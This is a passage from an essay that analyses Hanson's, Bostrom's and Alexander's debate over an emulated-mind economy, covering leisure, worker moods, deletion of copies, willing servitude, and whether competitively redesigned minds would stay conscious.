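An employer who can copy a rested mind may not need to give most workers any rest. As with Alexander's surgeon, the employer can delete each copy when it tires and start another from the rested version.

By Hanson's figures, a worker who rests for a minute recovers 1 per cent and avoids another 0.1 per cent of fatigue, so each later minute of work is 1.1 per cent more productive. This makes up for the lost minute only if she has nearly an hour and a half of work ahead of her. A copy made for a one-hour task should therefore never take a break. It would average 97 per cent of its rested performance, compared with 88 per cent for the worker who pauses every hour. Hanson expects employers to design many tasks to take about an hour, and many short-lived copies to last about that long.

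Restarting from a rested version doesn't suit every job. It works for a surgeon because the next operation doesn't depend on remembering the last one. But an engineer who had just worked out why a bridge design was failing would lose the discovery if her employer went back to the rested version. Emulations on long projects would still need breaks and sleep, so ordinary rest would probably last longest in that kind of work.

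Alexander's *Book Review* extends the idea to holidays. An employer could give an emulation one holiday and start all later copies from its refreshed state. The employer could also let the original take a holiday every day, make a thousand copies of it each morning, have them work for 24 hours and then delete them. Every copy would remember a life of constant holidays, but 99.9 per cent of the emulations would be working at any moment.

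The employer could also speed up a worker a thousandfold during her holiday, so that she had a week off in ten minutes. This would save time but not much money, because running costs rise with speed and the ten minutes would use about as much computing as a week at normal speed. Keeping one original on holiday is far cheaper per worker, so competition should favour it.

Under that arrangement, nearly all workers would remember plenty of leisure, but emulations would spend only about one hour in a thousand on it. If what matters is the time people spend enjoying valued activities, almost all of that time would be gone.

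### Retirement on ten dollars

Hanson expects the vast majority of working emulations to be near their most productive age, so older ones would have to stop working. Their retirement could be very cheap if they ran slowly. In Alexander's example, an emulation running at a thousandth of normal speed lives indefinitely on savings of $10.

If hardware cost $100 a year and savings returned 1 per cent a year, the same emulation would need $10,000 to retire at full speed. Alexander suggests that copies could pool their savings and choose one at random to retire, while the others disappeared. A thousand copies with $10 each would have enough. If all thousand instead retired at a thousandth of normal speed, together they would experience as much retirement each year as the single winner.

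If the emulation era lasted one or two calendar years, slow retirees would experience only about 9 to 18 hours of it. Alexander adds that other emulations could live through a week in a second and that some would have nuclear weapons. He thinks a war would probably destroy the retirees' data centre after they had experienced a couple of minutes.

But a return of 1 per cent looks far too low for an economy growing as fast as Hanson expects. If savings doubled every month, $10 would earn another $10 in the first month, while a month at full speed would cost $8.33. An emulation with only $10 could then stop working at once and keep running at full speed for as long as the growth lasted. She would fall behind anyone who saved everything, because her wealth would grow more slowly, but she would not become poor. Emulations with no savings would have to keep working.

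### Love and friendship at work

Hanson also defends human habits other than rest. In *Alexander on Age of Em* he argues that a wandering mind helps workers notice hidden problems and opportunities. He adds that people who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and take part in office politics, and that love and sex can help people form and keep those relationships.

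Some of these advantages come at other people's expense. A good office politician may win a promotion that a colleague would otherwise have had, without the company producing any more. An employer who could copy whole teams would compare their total output and have no reason to pay for rivalry inside them. Friendships would still be worth paying for if they led people to share information or catch one another's mistakes, and romance might be too if it kept a productive team together. A friendship or love affair that did nothing for output would only add to the employer's costs.

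*Book Review* includes an imaginary courtship, loosely based on Hanson's more abstract descriptions. A copy of Elon Musk meets a copy of Taylor Swift in a bar. He looks up what happens when Musks ask Swifts out and finds that the Swifts are receptive 87.35 per cent of the time. Councils of Musks and Swifts advise the couple on the problems such relationships usually have. With so much information, emulations could have love affairs that took less time from work than ours do.

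Then the Musk has to take a job running at 10,000 times human speed. The nightclub where the Swift sings runs at 100 times human speed and won't pay to speed her up, so he experiences 100 minutes for each of hers and they can't hold a normal conversation. She gives him her code, and he pays to run a fast copy of her when he is lonely. Love survives in this story, but the couple can't share a life because their employers need them at different speeds. Alexander doesn't expect even this to last, because he thinks employers would use mind tweaks to suppress sexual desire.

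### Art as a display of quality

People dance, joke, write poetry and throw parties, although these activities have no obvious practical use. Bostrom notes that our Stone Age ancestors did much the same, so the habits aren't just a product of modern comfort. One explanation is that these activities display qualities that are hard to observe directly. Only a fit peacock can grow and carry an extravagant tail, so peahens can treat the tail as a sign of fitness. Similarly, it takes wit to improvise a funny poem. If emulations still had to prove their qualities to partners, allies or customers, art and play might survive even though they took time from work. Bostrom finds this possibility hard to rule out, but he has three doubts about it.

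Many natural displays serve to attract mates, which emulations would not need to do because they would reproduce by copying. They could still have other people to impress. Bostrom himself quotes a writer who explains continental road systems and the Moon landings as contests for prestige between states.

Emulations might also be able to prove their qualities using fewer resources. Professional lenders already trust bank statements more than designer suits and Rolex watches. Bostrom imagines auditing firms that would inspect clients directly and confirm that they had the qualities they claimed. Faking a quality would still be difficult, but honest clients could prove their claims with few resources.

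An emulation would be especially easy to test, because an employer could run a copy of a programmer on a sample problem for an afternoon. But anyone with access to her file might steal it and run copies of her. She might therefore refuse to let strangers inspect it, and then she would have to impress them in some other way.

Bostrom is still unsure whether the surviving displays would be worth having. Rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth in potlatch ceremonies, and gang violence can also be a display. Music and humour arguably make life better whatever they show about the performer, but competition would favour displays that were the most convincing and used the fewest resources, whether or not anyone enjoyed them. Bostrom leaves open whether future displays would be more like the nightingale's song or the toad's croak.

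Some art could survive because people bought it. Wealthy biological humans would presumably still want songs and novels, and the Swift in Alexander's story sings for a living. Emulated artists who sold well could make many copies of themselves and might love their work. Competition would threaten unpaid art, which includes most poems and nearly all dancing.

### The early era and the long run

Hanson defends only the early emulation era, while Bostrom asks whether valued activities would survive in the long run. The amount of leisure that selection would remove during Hanson's era depends on how many times the population doubles.

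Hanson says on the book's website that the economy may double every few weeks. If the population doubled every three weeks, a line of emulations that never rested would double about 35 times in two years. A line that started at the same size but spent a tenth of its time on unproductive leisure would double about 31 times and end up with about 8 per cent of their combined population. Leisure would be much rarer by then, but it would still exist.

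The hundred doublings in the earlier example would take nearly six years at this rate, but they could not happen on Earth because they would multiply the population by about 10^30. If the first emulation ran on a one-kilogram computer, the final population's computers would weigh about two-thirds as much as the Sun. Growth would slow long before that, and the two lines would have to bid for a limited stock of hardware. Emulations whose leisure left them unable to pay the rent on their hardware would then disappear.

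Hanson could therefore be right about the early era and Bostrom right to worry about what follows. They hardly disagree on this question, since Hanson promises nothing about later periods. The distinction between periods is not very reassuring, however, because the long run, as Bostrom points out, "may actually be quite short" for minds that reproduce so quickly.

Separating the two periods does less to settle the dispute between Hanson and Alexander, because they disagree about the early era itself. Alexander expects employers to alter workers long before selection has had time to act. He also noticed that Hanson didn't seem sure emulations would keep their leisure. Research on breaks can't show which of them is right, because the people studied had ordinary brains and Alexander is predicting what employers would do with altered ones.

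## Whether the workers would be content, miserable or enslaved

A worker with no leisure, friends or art might still enjoy her day. Hanson expects most emulations to like their lives. Alexander expects employers to alter their emulations until they are permanently content, if the emulations have conscious thoughts at all. Bostrom raised the possibility that emulations would be miserable, but he claimed only that nobody could rule it out.

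### The most productive mood

Bostrom warns readers not to judge how an emulation would feel by imagining themselves in its place. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but an emulation might not. He thinks it somewhat more useful to ask how people feel now. In the surveys he cites, people around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Other surveys of how often people have recently had good and bad feelings give an average net score of about 0.52 on a scale from -1 to 1. Both averages are roughly three-quarters of the way up the scale.

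These figures describe life as a whole, although Bostrom introduces them as evidence about working hours. He also thinks it would be hazardous to extrapolate from them, because emulations might work much harder than we do but might also be free of illness, aches and hunger. He considers even these differences beside the point, because an operator could directly adjust an emulation's hedonic tone (how pleasant or unpleasant its experience is) with the software equivalent of a drug or brain surgery. A worker could therefore feel wretched or delighted whatever its virtual surroundings.

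Bostrom writes that "hedonic state would be a matter of choice." In his model, the owners of capital make that choice to maximize their return on investment, so how happy the workers are depends on which mood makes them most productive.

Suppose an owner starts a thousand copies of a bookkeeper at different mood settings and gives them all the same accounts. If the slightly worried copies do 2 per cent more work, the owner will use worried bookkeepers, and a rival who prefers cheerful ones will have higher costs. The same test might favour cheerful salespeople. The workforce could then contain many moods, and a small, very unhappy group could make average welfare negative. If 99 workers in every hundred had lives worth 1 and the other had a life worth minus 200, the average would be about minus 1.

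Competition would determine workers' moods only where mood affects output. If cheerful and gloomy bookkeepers worked equally well, even a slight preference for cheerfulness could decide which mood prevailed. Workers who controlled their own settings could also choose a mood that made them less productive. An emulation who earned 10 per cent more than the rent on her hardware could lose up to 9 per cent of her output this way and still keep running. But lenders deciding whose copies to finance would prefer someone who had chosen the more profitable mood.

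### Whether cheerfulness would still pay

A better argument from present happiness starts from the possibility that people in most times, places and jobs have been at least moderately happy. If so, that much happiness may have helped them survive, and it might help emulations too. Bostrom finds this inference weak, because a disposition that helped hunter-gatherers on the African savanna might not help altered workers in virtual reality.

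He suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved as a social signal. A cheerful person seems healthy, on good terms with others and confident about the future, which may have made such people popular. Evolution could then have made humans happier than they needed to be for practical tasks such as finding food. An employer who could test a copy of a worker wouldn't need her smile to know she was in good condition. Cheerfulness might still be useful with customers or colleagues, but much of the original reason for it would be gone.

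Happiness might also have drawbacks. Bostrom wonders whether happy minds use more energy, or are more prone to flights of fancy that most employers wouldn't want. An anxious worker might make fewer mistakes.

Research on today's workers helps only a little here. The short breaks that Albulescu and colleagues studied improved how people felt more than how much they produced, so well-being and output can change by different amounts, at least over a few minutes.

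Such results are very weak evidence about minds that an owner can edit. A break changes many things at once, while an owner could change a single feature of a worker's mood. Engineers might remove the anxious worker's unpleasant feeling and keep her attention to mistakes, or they might find that the feeling is what keeps her attentive. No experiment on ordinary people can show which is true, because nobody can yet separate the feeling from the attentiveness.

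### The treadmill and the palace

To show how miserable the workers could be, Bostrom asks the reader to imagine running on a steep treadmill with aching muscles, gasping for air. A timer shows that the next break, which will also be the runner's death, is more than 49 years away. The runner wishes they had never been born.

Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show podcast that he expects the typical emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed. At that speed, the runner's 49 years would pass in 18 calendar days, so a biological human would have little time to discover what was happening and stop it.

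Efficient work would probably not look like the treadmill. By Hanson's figures, tired workers produce less, so an employer would get more work by replacing each copy with a rested one after an hour or so. But this would reduce the suffering only if the pain came from tiredness. If the most productive state were itself painful, dividing 49 years of work into hour-long lives would mean about 430,000 copies suffering for an hour each. They would not have to think about the decades ahead, but the total time spent in pain would be the same.

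Bostrom also describes the opposite case. Emulations could work in pleasant surroundings, such as mountaintop palaces or beside blue lagoons. He thinks it matters more that most jobs might be done best in a mood of joyful eagerness. He calls this "perfectly possible" but doesn't say whether it is more likely than the treadmill.

Because the outcome is so uncertain, he thinks an escape hatch could be desirable, letting minds choose death if their lives became permanently worse than not existing. This would protect a worker only if she could still recognise that her life was bad and want to end it. An owner might edit out that wish without removing the suffering. Competition could have the same effect more slowly, because emulations who chose death would make fewer copies than those who stayed. Low use of the escape hatch would therefore be poor evidence that the workers were content.

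### Why some emulations would accept deletion

Bostrom titled part of his chapter "Voluntary slavery, casual death". *Superintelligence 18* summarises this part as saying that digital workers might live much like slaves even if they were not literally slaves, and that employers might select workers who liked living that way. It would often be convenient to copy an emulation for a task and turn the copy off afterwards.

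When the reading group discussed this in January 2015, one participant thought it fanciful that employers would look for people eager to donate everything to them, because workers on near-subsistence wages would have little to donate. Employers would need only people willing to make copies of themselves that would work for those wages, and there might be plenty of them. Another thought employers could find people who would agree to much more. Egoists who cared nothing for their copies would let an employer make copies while promising almost nothing about how they would be treated. Some emulations facing starvation would accept extensive changes to their minds in return for a guarantee that they wouldn't be left in abject pain.

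An egoist's consent means little to the copy, which is also an egoist and will care what happens to itself once it exists. Employers who wanted cooperative short-lived copies would do better to choose people who didn't mind being the copy that ends.

Hanson thinks such people exist. *Book Review* refers to his essay *Is Forgotten Party Death?*, whose title suggests a comparison with a forgotten evening. A guest who drinks too much may forget the party, but her friends don't mourn her. Similarly, when a copy that ran for an hour ends, someone remains who shares all its earlier memories and lacks only the last hour. If a thousand other copies of her were running, a worker might feel that going to sleep for good was only handing over to another version of herself.

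The comparison works best for very short lives. A copy that had lived apart from the others for twenty years would have friendships and memories that none of them shared, so far more would be lost with it. There is a difference even after an hour, because the guest who attended the party wakes up the next morning without remembering it, while the copy that did the work never wakes up. This may not matter to people who think survival depends on shared memories and character, but it will matter to people who think it depends on one continuous stream of experience.

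A company that filled a thousand jobs around the clock with copies that each ran for an hour would end about 8.8 million copies a year. If each ending counted as a death, seven such companies would cause about as many deaths a year as now occur worldwide.

Alexander says it hardly matters whether Hanson's view of deletion is correct, because at least some emulations will hold it and volunteer. He is right about the forecast, but whether the view is correct still matters for judging the practice. Suppose only one emulation in a million accepts deletion, and an employer makes a million copies of her. Every worker surveyed would then approve, but the survey would only have recorded one person's opinion a million times.

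Employers can get a genuinely happy workforce by choosing people who enjoy the job. But if they choose people who believe that deletion is harmless, the workers' agreement is not evidence of whether they are right. The people who refused could be wrong too, because they inherited their fear of death from ancestors who had no backups.

Members of the reading group also discussed what copies might do to one another. One proposed treating an original and all her copies as a single "citizen unit", which would run its own affairs and end any members it couldn't afford to keep. Another asked how the law could then prevent abuse. If a unit could kill its members without penalty, it could force them to do anything by threatening them with death. A person might also arrange, before copying herself, for one copy to suffer so that another would benefit. The suffering copy would have agreed to this before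 the copying, but might well want to appeal.

### Whether low pay resembles slavery

Hanson objected to the comparison with slavery in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, writing that "having a low wage is just not like being a slave", since most people in history were poor but did not live as slaves do. He also pointed to the comforts he expects emulations to have despite low pay.

Other participants doubted that these comforts would count for much. One thought luxurious surroundings could give people only limited pleasure. Any comfort that distracted workers would also put them at a disadvantage, so competition might leave the palaces only to workers who hardly noticed them.

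One commenter asked Hanson what separated the poor from slaves, arguing that the poor also had to do work they hated to survive, and that some slaves had better housing than many free people. A reply, apparently from Hanson, pointed out that most poor people in history were not employees. This is a fair point about peasants who farmed their own land, but it doesn't apply much to emulations, who have to rent the hardware they run on. An emulation who can't find paid work and has no savings stops running.

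According to *Book Review*, Hanson expects little slavery among emulations for three reasons. He thinks that the rule of law will be strong, that free workers are more productive, and that employers would gain little by enslaving someone they could hire at a subsistence wage. The third reason is less comforting than it sounds, because it assumes that free workers earn hardly more than an owner would have to spend on them.

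Unlike a slave, a free worker would still have the right to keep her savings and leave. That right could be valuable in an economy growing so fast that even tiny savings would pay for retirement. At Alexander's price of $100 a year for hardware, a worker who earned 10 per cent more than this could save $20 in two years of her own time. If her wages were only 1 per cent above her costs, saving the same amount would take twenty years. A copy that owed a lender all its spare earnings could never leave.

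Short-lived copies would end long before they could save anything. The right to leave would also do little for an emulation whose employer controlled her reward system, since she might never want to leave.

### Whether contentment would be enough

Many people would object to a race of willing servants, however happy the servants were. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, defends this reaction in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024). He considers AI systems that matter morally and are about as intelligent as humans. They love serving people, have no other desires and are free to leave. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves.

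One of Bales's reasons is that the servants' goals would all depend on someone else's. An AI servant might want to cook, for example, only because a human wants to eat. Bales compares it to a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he likes and has sex whenever he wants to, though even she would have some wishes of her own and the AI servant would have none. His other reason is that the servants' desires would be designed to make them useful to someone else. A person's desires have many causes, but normally nobody designs them for that purpose.

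Emulations begin as copies of people with their own histories. Bales is not writing about them, but he uses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele that shows why those histories might matter. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is less industrious, so a dean hypnotises her into having Ann's attitude to work. The two now think alike, yet it seems that Ann is autonomous and that the dean has taken away much of Beth's autonomy. An employer who copies a surgeon because she loves her work is creating a worker like Ann, while one who uses mind tweaks to make a reluctant surgeon love her work is creating a worker like Beth.

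On this view, Hanson's selected workaholics have a better claim to be free than Alexander's altered workers, even if both are equally happy. The freedom of Ann's copy is still open to some doubt, because she exists only to be useful to her employer. But her employer didn't give her the love of surgery. She inherited it from Ann, who had acquired it in the ordinary way.

Bales argues only that there is a moral reason against creating willing servants, and other considerations could outweigh that reason. Someone can accept his argument and still think the servants' lives are worth living.

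Bostrom allows for such objections in a footnote. He writes that the outcome might be "deeply morally objectionable" even if all the workers were constantly pleased with their condition, though moral theories differ on why. He adds that their well-being would still be important in any plausible judgement of the outcome. If the workers were content, there would be no reason to fear that their lives made the outcome worse than extinction, but people could still object that a much better future had been lost.

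Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could object to this economy even if its workers were content, because it might waste most of the pleasure that the same hardware could have produced. Alexander notes in *Book Review* that if employers stimulated their workers' reward systems generously, the result would be a "lite version" of a universe turned into hedonium, meaning matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. But competition gives employers no reason to be generous. They would make workers as happy as the job required, and stop there if more happiness slowed the work down.

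## Whether the workers would still be conscious

A worker can be content or miserable only if it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. Bostrom thought competition might remove consciousness along with leisure and art, though he didn't predict this. Alexander thought many possible futures, but certainly not all, led to a world like this.

### Outsourcing a mind piece by piece

In Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", some people upload themselves and make many copies. Neuroscience and AI improve until engineers can isolate parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. These modules might need training before they could work together. Modules that followed a common standard would communicate better and earn more, so their owners would have a reason to standardise. Several standards might survive, with some modules specialising in translating between them.

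Emulations could buy abilities instead of keeping them. In Bostrom's example, an emulation who needs arithmetic only for her accounts buys time from a company called Arithmetic-Modules Inc. She then hires a professional language module to put her thoughts into words, and an executive module to scan her goals, manage her assets and make decisions about her personal life. Bostrom compares emulations who keep these abilities to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and says they would lose out over time.

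Each of these purchases requires the emulation to tell the seller more about herself than the last. An arithmetic module needs only the numbers, but a language module needs information about what she is trying to say, and an executive module needs information about nearly everything she wants. Once she has bought the executive module, little might remain of her except a list of goals and a bank account.

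Bostrom cites the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because buying every service on the market has its own costs. Similar overhead could limit how much of her mind an emulation outsources. Suppose her language ability takes up 10 per cent of her hardware, and a shared module could do the same work using 2 per cent. If explaining her thoughts to the module used another 9 per cent, outsourcing would take 11 per cent in total, and she would do better to keep her own.

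Bostrom accepted that the most efficient unit might be roughly the size of a human mind, because the mathematics, language and executive modules might have to fit one another so closely that standard parts would hardly work. But he saw no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human-type minds may be the best design only for human brains, which nobody can copy or connect to one another at high speed. Without those limits, the most efficient systems might be single modules, vast colonies of modules, or minds as complex as ours with a completely different structure.

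Bostrom thought the value of such systems would depend on whether they were conscious. Most people assume that a multinational company feels nothing beyond what its employees feel, and would close it without regret if it no longer benefited anyone. They also don't think a surgeon harms anyone by removing brain tissue that causes epilepsy. A future society might contain only things like these, and so have no member whose welfare mattered, even if it were far more intelligent and intricate than ours. Bostrom called this an "uninhabited society".

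Outsourcing alone wouldn't necessarily produce such a society. Using a calculator doesn't make a person less conscious, and modules taken from several conscious minds might form a new conscious mind once connected. Bostrom asks readers to imagine a world where no such mind forms, but he doesn't show that one couldn't.

### "A Disneyland with no children"

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put more weight on redesign, suggesting that pleasure and pain might disappear as emulations gave way to AI, because they may not be the best way to motivate a complex artificial agent. Such an agent might instead have an explicit utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. A warehouse manager with this design would prevent fires because burnt stock had a low score, not because it felt afraid. It might still have experiences, such as seeing colours, but none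 of them would feel good or bad.

The workers might not be conscious at all. Bostrom thought this risk was clearest for AI that engineers designed from scratch, since its structure might be very unlike a brain's. But starting with conscious emulations wouldn't remove the risk, because engineers might still build new kinds of AI to compete with them, or repeatedly modify the emulations until they no longer resembled human minds.

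Bostrom wrote that this outcome "could involve the elimination of almost all value from the future". *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* quotes his description of a society full of economic and technological wonders with nobody there to benefit, which he called "a Disneyland with no children".

### Alexander's hope, and his later doubt

Alexander replied in 2014 with what he called "a very faint glimmer of hope". He imagined competition ending with tiny, extremely fast economic agents that acted almost entirely by reflex. Scientists who captured a metre-wide sphere of this economy would find it pointless to follow each agent. They would instead look for regularities in the whole, and the sphere would seem to have its own laws of physics.

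Alexander hoped that new life might arise within the economy's regularities. In the Game of Life, a mathematical model in which squares on a grid turn on and off according to simple rules, some patterns can copy themselves. Transactions between the agents might form self-copying patterns too. These could mutate, compete and perhaps develop into intelligent creatures, who would study the underlying economy as we study matter. Competition wouldn't stop this, because each agent would still do whatever was most profitable. Alexander also wondered whether the whole economy might come to resemble an organism, as an ant colony does.

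Alexander's hope that patterns of trade could evolve into new conscious creatures comes from the half of his post that he called crackpottery. Nobody knows whether trade could produce patterns stable enough to evolve. Even if it did, the new creatures might end up in a Malthusian trap of their own, as he pointed out. His hope also conflicts with the common assumption that a company has no experiences beyond those of its employees. If patterns of transactions can be conscious, parts of today's economy might be conscious already. And the original workers would not benefit, because competition would already have eliminated their minds.

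Alexander had a different reason in 2016 for doubting whether to call fully tweaked emulations conscious. He wrote in *Book Review* that "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". That is a poor reason to think they have no experiences, though it may be a reason to value those experiences less. Someone in severe pain is conscious even if they have no interesting thoughts. A surgeon concentrating on stitching a vein is no less conscious than one whose mind is wandering, and the stimulants Alexander describes usually make people more alert.

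In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that thoughtless workers wouldn't be the most productive in the early emulation era. This is a reason to expect conscious workers only if productive thinking requires experience.

### Whether useful thought requires experience

Competition could remove consciousness only if unconscious workers could do the economy's work, and do it more cheaply than conscious ones. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether unconscious workers could do the work at all.

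*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends the view that acting on intentions doesn't by definition require consciousness. The two may go together in humans and other animals only because of how those animals work. *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) makes the stronger claim that machines could do everything our minds need to do without any awareness, though it accepts that intelligence and awareness are linked in animals like us.

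Blindsight is the best-known human example of perception without experience. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess the position of objects there far better than chance. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, uses blindsight as a model of how most animals perceive the world. He argues that conscious sensation evolved long after brains developed a "global workspace", a system that makes selected information available to many mental processes at once.

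However, blindsight is much less useful than sight. People who have it usually need prompting before they will guess, which would make them unsuited to work such as surgery. Humphrey believes that a conscious self gives animals crucial psychological benefits. His work therefore suggests that experience and thought can be separated, but that separating them has disadvantages.

Language models may be a better example, because people already pay for their work. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combined evidence from several perspectives on consciousness and found that, on balance, it counted against the language models of 2024 being conscious. The evidence against them was far weaker than the evidence against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and on some perspectives the evidence favoured their being conscious. If those models had no experiences, some valuable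 thinking already happens without any. But they could do only part of an emulated engineer's work, so they don't show that all of it could be done without experiences.

Whether the workers would still be conscious depends largely on what consciousness consists of. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes a list of fourteen indicators of consciousness that a large team of researchers drew from neuroscientific theories. Some theories imply that a worker could stay conscious after extensive redesign, while others imply that no emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious even before any redesign.

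| Theory or view | What it says consciousness requires | A faithful emulation | A heavily modified worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | A system that shares selected information across the mind | Conscious | Conscious if its modules still share information in this way |
| Higher-order theories | Awareness of one's own mental states | Conscious | May lose consciousness if engineers remove this self-monitoring |
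| Attention schema theory | A simplified inner model of one's own attention | Conscious, or under the same illusion of consciousness as humans | The same, as long as it keeps such a model |
| Integrated information theory | A physical structure whose parts affect one another in the right way | Not conscious on an ordinary computer | Depends on the hardware |
| Views that tie consciousness to life | A living organism | Not conscious | Not conscious |

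The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who holds a higher-order theory, thinks consciousness needs a system that forms general beliefs and makes rational decisions. On his view, an emulation could probably outsource arithmetic and stay conscious. Outsourcing its executive functions to a separate module would be riskier, and if anything were conscious afterwards, it might be the module.

Theories also differ on how much of a mind engineers could remove before it stopped being conscious. According to *Consciousness at sea*, some higher-order theories imply that consciousness arose only recently, with language or other sophisticated tools of human thought. A worker who gave up language might then stop being conscious. Accounts at the other extreme hold that all living things are conscious. If consciousness depends on being alive, people would lose it when they uploaded, before competition led to any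 changes in their minds.

### Whether consciousness would pay for itself

Biologists haven't settled what consciousness is for. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) say in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, their introduction to a collection of papers on the question, that the field has not yet fully engaged with it. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* distinguishes three possibilities. Consciousness may have evolved because it was useful, it may be an inseparable part of something else that was useful, or it may be a useless by-product.

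If consciousness is useful, it should survive until someone finds a way to do the same job with fewer resources. If it is an inseparable part of some useful ability, it should last as long as workers need that ability. If it is a by-product with no effects, competition can't act on it directly, because it uses no energy beyond what the underlying brain process already uses and doesn't change a worker's output. It would then disappear only by accident, if a more efficient process replaced the one that produced it.

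In all three cases, the answer depends on the cost of the process that consciousness requires. Suppose an emulation's hardware costs $100 a year and this process takes up 5 per cent of it. If a modified version could do the same work without the process, it would cost $95. Once wages fell to $96, the original could no longer pay for its hardware. But if the process raised a worker's output by more than about 5.3 per cent, it would pay for itself and employers would keep it.

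A commenter on Hanson's post argued that a company would always choose an emulation that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, and that copies of one slightly improved worker could take over a whole industry.

Consciousness may help people deal with the unfamiliar. *What is consciousness and what it is for* cites research that links it to complex tasks, particularly new ones or those that need flexibility, though it adds that many authors give consciousness no function. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* also finds no definitive answer about its function, and describes one view, conscious inessentialism, that consciousness is unnecessary for most behaviour. If consciousness mainly helps with new problems, a module that checked invoices all day would be more likely to lose it than an engineer designing an unusual bridge. The outsourcing scenario would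 then be especially dangerous, because it divides work into narrow, repetitive tasks.

Consciousness might also help with motivation. *The value of consciousness* argues that experiences signal how good or bad a state is for an animal. Pain, for example, helps an animal avoid injury. On this theory, a signal feels like something only when the right kind of system uses it to control behaviour. Emulations would have no bodies to protect, so some of these signals would lose their purpose, but workers would still need to know whether a job was going well. Bostrom's utility function is meant to tell them without pleasure or pain. The theory leaves open whether the function's scores would also feel like something if a worker used them to control its behaviour much as we use pain.

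In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares consciousness to a holiday. A demanding employer might allow only as much holiday as workers need to be productive, and would prefer workers who needed none. Carlsmith asks whether extreme competition would likewise leave workers with only as much consciousness as they need to be productive, or none if they need none.

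In Forethought's interview *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith tells Fin Moorhouse that he expects capable AI systems to be conscious if consciousness is part of having a detailed model of oneself and tracking one's own mental states, because they will need those abilities. But consciousness may be only one of many ways to solve the problems that brains face. Carlsmith compares it to feathers, which a species could fly without. Consciousness could also be a spandrel, a side effect of other features. In either case, there would be much less reason to expect it in minds that competition had shaped differently.

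Carlsmith expects the winners of a very long competition to be intelligent. Locusts and cancers spread quickly, but they can't plan ahead or build spaceships, so they would lose to something that could. He therefore imagines "godlike minds" with astonishing technology and a deep understanding of the universe, very different from Alexander's tiny agents acting by reflex. He adds that these minds might not be conscious.

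### Faithful copies and distant successors

A faithful emulation is the least likely kind of digital worker to have lost its consciousness. Carlsmith supports this with a thought experiment in which you discover that your brain is a computer made of gold, and someone runs exactly the same program on a computer made of silver. The silver version would behave as you do and say that it was conscious. You know that you are conscious by examining your own mind, without checking what your brain is made of. The silver version would go through the same process and reach the same conclusion.

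Carlsmith is careful about applying this to real brains, which may not be computers in the same sense. It might be physically impossible to replace a brain's parts one by one, because the rest of the brain may depend on the exact properties of molecules such as ATP, which supplies cells with energy. He also takes seriously the objection that a simulated brain may not be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. But when Moorhouse asks him to imagine a patient who wakes from surgery with a computer in place of her brain and says that she feels the same as before, Carlsmith thinks the most natural conclusion is that she is conscious. He thinks the arguments that only biology can produce consciousness are much weaker than their supporters believe.

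A faithful emulation is also more likely to be conscious than a newly designed mind. Nobody knows which features of the brain produce consciousness, but an emulation that copied all the relevant processes would include the right ones anyway. Carlsmith compares people who build new kinds of minds to people who know nothing about flight and build a birdlike machine that may flap its wings but probably won't fly.

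Someone who modified an emulation would start with a conscious mind and remove parts to make it run more efficiently, without ever being able to check whether it was still conscious. If each of a hundred modifications independently had a 1 per cent chance of ending consciousness, the chance that at least one did so would be about 63 per cent. Employers would test each change by its effect on output, so they would notice the loss only if it made the worker less productive.

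Asking the workers whether they were conscious would become less useful over time. An original emulation would talk about its experiences for the same reasons as the person it came from, but an employer could edit what a modified worker said. A company might keep talk of experiences in workers who dealt with customers and remove it from those who didn't. Carlsmith expects people to care more about AI systems with faces and personalities than about those that manage data out of sight, much as they care more about dogs than chickens. The public might therefore worry about workers who weren't conscious and overlook others who were.

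There may also be no exact moment at which consciousness ends. On what Carlsmith calls the deflationary view, asking whether something is conscious is like asking whether a virus is alive. Once we know everything the system does, no further fact is left to discover, and we only have to decide how to use the word. He finds this view scientifically comfortable but can't bring himself to believe it, because his own consciousness seems to him a much deeper fact. If the view is right, a modified worker might be a borderline case, and people would have to decide how much they cared about it.

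Hanson's workers would probably be conscious if any emulation could be, because engineers could change them only slightly. Alexander's workers would be closer to the originals than he suggests, because stimulants and control of the reward system would change what they wanted and noticed but leave most of their brain structure intact. They are therefore more likely to be conscious than Bostrom's redesigned successors, and an employer who controlled their rewards could still make them suffer.

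## Whether the outcome could be prevented or reversed

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent. Suppose an emulation economy kept its workers in misery for two calendar years, and a government then ended the competition and restored their free time. Those years would have been terrible, but most of the future's potential good would remain possible. Anyone who calls the emulation economy an existential catastrophe therefore has to argue that people would fail to prevent it and could not undo it later.

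The outcome seems easy to reverse in one respect, because emulations are files. People could be stored as they were before the competition began and run again centuries later. Assadi makes a similar point about advanced AI systems, whose owners might reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. For individuals, Bostrom suggested "safety pacts", in which an emulation would copy herself before a risky enhancement and authorize the copy to reverse the change within a set period if the copy judged that the change had made her worse.

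Restored people would need hardware, which by then would belong to the winners of the competition. Safety pacts are also vulnerable to competition, because an overseer costs money to run and emulations without one would have lower costs. Prevention is safer because the loss can be undone only while someone who regrets it still has enough power to act.

### Keeping fitness-maximizers out

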